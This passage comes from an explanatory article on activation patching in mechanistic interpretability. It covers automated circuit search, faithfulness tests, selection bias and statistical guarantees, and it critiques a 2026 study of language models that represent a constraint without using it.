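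The sample used to calculate the correction has to be representative. Calculating it from the largest estimates alone raised the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the John and Mary task. Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Automated circuit search

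A program can also use patching to search for a whole circuit. ACDC, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), starts at the output and works backwards, patching one connection at a time with its corrupted activation. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection. Otherwise it keeps the connection and tests those that feed into it. On the task of completing a sentence with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. ACDC never restores a connection, so if two connections can substitute for each other, it can remove the first it tests and keep the second. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced the exact patches with gradient estimates. This was much faster and recovered known circuits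 better, even though on one task the estimates explained only about 27% of the variance in the exact effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues explain that ranking the connections correctly matters more than scoring each one accurately. Syed and colleagues suggest screening with gradients first, then running ACDC on the connections that remain.

### Testing the shortlist

Exact patching removes false alarms from the shortlist but doesn't find components that the screen missed. To look for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the components that were left out. They compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't, and calculate how large an effect any missed component could have. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which may not hold when the patched components interact.

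A large exact effect can still have several explanations. Suppose researchers have a shortlist of ten heads that seem to carry the false capital of Poland. They patch all ten together into prompts that name Madrid, where the total effect of changing Madrid to London is 8. These results are invented:

| Heads patched | City in the donor prompt | Prompts tested | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
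| Ten chosen heads | London | Those used in the screen | 5.1 |
| Ten chosen heads | London | New prompts | 4.2 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | London | New prompts | 0.3 |
| Ten chosen heads | None | New prompts | 2.0 |

Patching ten random heads has little effect. The researchers should repeat this with several random sets, because a single set may include an important head by chance. The donor prompt without a city can't supply "London", but it still overwrites the heads' information about Madrid. This alone raises the logit difference by 2.0, nearly half of the total increase of 4.2. The other 2.2 depends on the donor naming London.

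Wessel used a stricter version of the donor test in her study of word patterns. Patching 16 of Gemma 2-2B's 208 heads from ABA donors raised ABA accuracy to 56% on prompts without examples. When the donors followed the ABB rule, the model gave the ABB answer to the same prompts 73% of the time, so the donor's rule determined which answer became more common. She also tried adding a vector to the residual stream instead of patching heads. Random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to 0.5%, so her vector didn't work merely by disturbing the model.

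Claims about a circuit also need a test of faithfulness, which measures how much of the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. By this measure, the John and Mary circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. Researchers have also judged search methods by how much their circuits overlap with a known one, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that high overlap doesn't guarantee faithfulness. For example, if a behaviour depends on a chain of 20 connections, a search that finds 19 of them produces a circuit with 95% overlap that doesn't work. Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee faithfulness either, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang acknowledge, because a circuit's components have to work together.

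### Why the best result looks too good

In the invented example, the effect fell from 5.1 to 4.2 on new prompts. Some decline is normal when researchers choose the components with the largest measured effects. A component can rank highly because its true effect is large or because the original prompts happened to inflate the measurement, and both are usually true of the top-ranked components. Statisticians call this overestimate of the selected effects the winner's curse.

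Suppose that none of the 2,160 combinations of head and position has any average effect, and that differences between prompts give each measured average a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 2,160 results will be about 0.35. On new prompts, the expected effect of that combination is zero.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, finds that the exaggeration is largest when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the leading candidates are nearly tied, and small when there is a clear winner. In a patching study, the estimate for one dominant head may therefore be nearly right, but the estimate for a tenth-ranked head that is barely ahead of the eleventh needs more caution.

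Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing components on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes this point about researchers who try several instructions for a model and report the best score. That score is biased even without any training, because the same data was used for both selection and evaluation. Patching studies involve many such choices, including the layer, the position, the number of heads and any factor that multiplies an activation. Researchers should settle all of them before looking at the new prompts, which should preferably use different names and wording.

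### Knowing a constraint without using it

Many models have said that someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away should walk rather than drive, although the car has to be there. The models may not have worked out that the car has to be there, or they may have worked it out but not used it in the answer. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to find out which.

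Each of the 100 scenarios has four versions. The original version leaves the constraint implicit. The "removed" version changes the situation so that the constraint no longer applies, the "explicit" version states the constraint, and the "filler" version adds a neutral sentence of similar length instead. The removed version tests whether a model applies the constraint only when it is relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 89% of the original scenarios correctly but only 60% of the removed ones, so some of its success on the originals may come from a general preference for the more cautious answer.

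Li and colleagues then examined the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, at the last token of the prompt. They set a pass mark for each test in advance:

| Test | Pass mark | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: accuracy of a probe that separates original from removed versions | Above 80% | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Symmetry: difference in the probe's accuracy between the two versions | Within 5 points | 1.1 | 2.4 |
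| Routing: correlation of the probe's score with the preference for the right answer | Above 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Repair: effect of the patch on original versions | Above +1 | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Repair: effect of the patch on removed versions | Within ±1 | −0.84 | +0.03 |

For the repair test, Li and colleagues took the state from the explicit version, at the layer where the probe was most accurate, and patched it into the other versions. They measured the log probability of the right answer minus that of the tempting wrong one. In Qwen3-14B, this difference rose from 1.40 to 7.78 on the original versions, which multiplies the odds of the right answer relative to the wrong one by about 590. In GPT-OSS-20B, it hardly changed. They conclude that both models represent the constraint, and that such failures occur because this information doesn't reach the decision.

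Asking these questions separately improves on reporting one probe or one patch, but the evidence is stronger for some answers than for others. The probe separates two versions of a text, so it may detect typical differences in wording instead of an inferred constraint. The routing test results also didn't predict the repair test results. The correlation was weaker in Qwen3-14B, the model in which the patch worked.

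The result for Qwen3-14B shows that the patched state can strongly affect the answer, but not what in the state was responsible. By layer 27 of 40, the last position may already hold the answer "drive" as well as the constraint behind it. The patch had only a small effect on the removed versions, which is some evidence against a simple transfer of the answer. But this is also odd if the state carried the constraint, because a state that signals "the car has to be there" should have pushed those answers towards driving too. A donor from the filler version or from another scenario could help separate these explanations. The paper's methods section mentions a test with shuffled donors and tests at other layers, but the appendix it refers to doesn't report their results. The averages also include scenarios that the model already got right, so they don't show how many wrong answers the patch corrected.

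The result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues don't report the model's preference for the right answer on the explicit versions, so the total effect is unknown. If that preference was close to the original 0.49, the patch had almost nothing to restore. This is possible even though stating the constraint raised the model's accuracy from 77% to 94%. GPT-OSS-20B normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the probabilities directly after the prompt may not reflect its final choice. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that patching several layers might succeed where patching one failed. The failed repair is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe detected.

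### Statistical guarantees

Even a well-controlled study tests only a sample of prompts. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes that researchers state which prompts and interventions a claim covers, and report how precisely they have measured the average effect across all of them. For patching, Asiaee measures the effect with the normalised score, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This clipping simplifies the statistics, but it gives a patch that pushes the model further towards the wrong answer the same score as one that does nothing.

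For $n$ randomly drawn tests and an allowed error probability $\alpha$, a standard result puts the true average within this distance of the measured one:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

With 95% confidence, the margin is 0.14 for 100 tests and 0.04 for 1,000. The formula requires researchers to fix $n$ in advance. If they keep checking and stop as soon as the result looks good, each check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test. The probability that all the ranges contain the true average is at least 95%, so researchers can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

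Selecting components from many candidates also requires a statistical correction. The simplest one divides the allowed error rate by the number of candidates. With 2,160 candidates and 100 tests each, this widens the margin of error from 0.14 to 0.24. If researchers select ten candidates on one set of prompts and test them on another, they need to correct for only those ten.

Asiaee tested the method on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 heads from the circuit recovered an average of 97% of the clean logit difference. The simplest confidence sequence needed 1,875 tests to establish that the true average was at least 90%. A version that uses how little the results varied needed 102.

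The guarantee covers only the population of tests the researcher chose. In a small image classifier, Asiaee replaced a layer's 512 neurons with a simplified version that kept 256. The simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time when interventions swapped each remaining neuron with a probability of 10%, but 69% of the time when the probability was 50%.

A confidence range also can't determine what an effect means, as Asiaee acknowledges. An effect that comes from a hidden pathway can be just as consistent as one from the model's ordinary mechanism. Restoring only the three name movers recovered 96% of the clean logit difference, and after 840 tests the method certified an average of at least 95%. But the restored outputs already include the effect of the earlier heads that directed the name movers to "Mary", so the certificate covers inserting those three outputs and doesn't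 establish that three heads are enough to do the task.
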